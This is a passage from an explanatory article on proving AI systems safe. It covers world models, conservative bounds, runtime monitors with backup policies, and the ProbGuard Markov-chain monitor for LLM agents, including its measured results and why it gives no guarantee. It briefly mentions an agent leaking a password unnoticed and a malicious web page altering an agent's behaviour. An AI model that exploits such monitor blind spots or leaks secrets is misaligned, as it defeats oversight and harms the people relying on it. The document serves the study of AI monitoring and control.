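- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.
- An AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need a predictable world, so accurate world models must be possible.

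Explicit assumptions are an advantage because engineers can test them one by one. But the model can include only the uncertainty that someone has thought of. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because ruling out harm requires more knowledge than causing it. A burglar needs to find only one unlocked window, while a proof that the house is secure has to cover every window and door. An AI's own predictions might also be accurate but in a form that no person could audit.

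#### Narrow domains

A more practical answer is to model less of the world. For early applications, Dalrymple prefers systems that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose behaviour is not too sensitive to initial conditions. An electricity grid is a plausible candidate. The AI's possible actions must also be limited. A grid model may be enough if the controller can only set the output of power stations, but if it can also send messages to staff, the model has to cover how they might respond.

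#### Conservative bounds

Engineers can also avoid predicting human behaviour in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a world model that allows a whole class of human behaviour and proving safety for every case in it. For example, engineers do not have to model how pedestrians think if they assume that a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, but a car that has to be safe under this assumption may drive very slowly past every pavement.

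Some harms can be prevented with simpler limits. Kolly and Segerie give Dalrymple's example that keeping music below 80 decibels protects people's hearing, whatever the music is. Nobody has a comparable limit for manipulation.

#### Checks during operation

Finally, a monitor can check whether incoming data still fit the model. Dalrymple proposes such a monitor along with a backup policy that has stronger guarantees and takes over when the system can no longer verify its main policy. Because the backup cannot rely on the assumptions that have just failed, the one in Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example meets a smaller specification under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

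As with the drone in strong wind, this works if the mismatch appears before the harm and leaves time to react. A car can often slow down when its sensors disagree, but if an AI agent leaks a password, every reading may look normal until someone uses the password.

### A small Markov chain fitted to an agent's logs

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a project first called Pro2Guard, apply model checking to agents that a large language model controls. They don't try to model the language model itself. Instead, they describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no conditions and learn how it moves between them:

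1. An expert writes a safety rule, such as "never leave the kitchen while the stove is on".
2. The conditions in the rule define the states. Here, "stove on" and "in the kitchen" give four combinations. The expert can also exclude impossible states and transitions.
3. The program counts transitions in the agent's logs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on in the next step 31 times, which gives a probability of 0.17.
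4. While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops it.

Rules with deadlines need some memory, so Wang and Wei add a countdown to the state. For a rule that a car must start within 10 seconds of a green light, the countdown has 100 steps of a tenth of a second.

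#### What they measured

In simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it finished fewer tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on a driving system that does not use a language model, with 30 recorded runs for each of seven scenarios. It warned before every violation. When set to warn once the predicted probability of staying safe fell below 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but the average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, too late for any car to brake, to 15.84 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, the range was 0.77 to 38.66 seconds.

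These results are good for a monitor that needs little compute, but the thresholds are far from the 0.995 in the earlier contracts, and the underlying probabilities are estimates.

#### Why the chain gives no guarantee

The agent may still do something that never appears in the logs. If it visits a state 184 times without doing some dangerous thing, we can be 95% confident only that the probability is below 1.6% per visit. That still allows up to a 28% chance that it happens at least once in the next 20 visits. By default, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every permitted transition, so unseen transitions get a small probability that is not based on data. In the driving tests, it used the raw frequencies and treated any transition missing from the 30 runs as impossible, whereas an over-approximation would have to allow it.

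The states also merge situations in which the agent behaves differently, as in the example of the room with two doors. A language model chooses its next action based on the whole conversation, but the states record only the stove and the room. Suppose the agent leaves a lit stove with probability 0.5 if someone has just asked it to fetch a parcel, and 0.02 otherwise. If half the logs contain such a request, the chain's estimate is 0.26 in both cases. More logs would make that estimate more precise without separating the two cases.

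Wang and Wei give a PAC bound for the learned chain, but it assumes that the true system is a Markov chain over the same states, and it can require an enormous amount of data. In driving, where the same state often persists for a long time, small errors in the transition probabilities can grow by a factor of 10⁷ or more in the final answer. Their general formula then requires more than 10¹⁶ visits to each state to keep the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. They switch to a bound that needs less data for a single property, but acknowledge that 30 runs are far too few for certification.

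Even a perfect chain could go out of date. The logs record how the agent behaved without warnings, but each warning changes its prompt and so could change its behaviour. A new version of the language model or a malicious web page could change that behaviour much more.

An interlock, like the one that rejects dangerous motor commands, would give a stronger guarantee. Engineers could verify a switch that cuts power to the stove whenever the agent leaves the kitchen, without modelling the language model.

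### Which disagreements experiments could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts that nobody has measured yet. One is whether sound bounds can be tight enough to be useful. A prototype for part of a real grid would provide evidence, and the lack of prototypes is the main concern in a later review among the comments on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. Another dispute is about how much AI reduces the effort that proofs require, and Dalrymple's suggested demonstration, a formally verified firewall, could help settle it.

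For language-model agents, researchers could compare a chain's predictions with new logs, grouped by what happened earlier in the conversation. If outcomes from the same state differ widely between groups, the states are too coarse. Researchers could also introduce changes that the chain does not include and measure how often a monitor detects them in time.

Other disputes are not empirical. A proof about a model does not cover effects the model leaves out, and more data cannot settle how much risk society should accept.

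How easily engineers can test whether a world model is accurate enough depends on where the system is used. The week-long guarantee above required an error rate of about one in a million per minute. To support that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million minutes, or 5.7 years, without a mismatch between model and reality. A hundred identical grid controllers could collect this much evidence in three weeks if they all worked under the conditions the guarantee covers. A single AI system that keeps changing its own surroundings might never face the same conditions twice, so even 5.7 years of operation might not provide the evidence needed.
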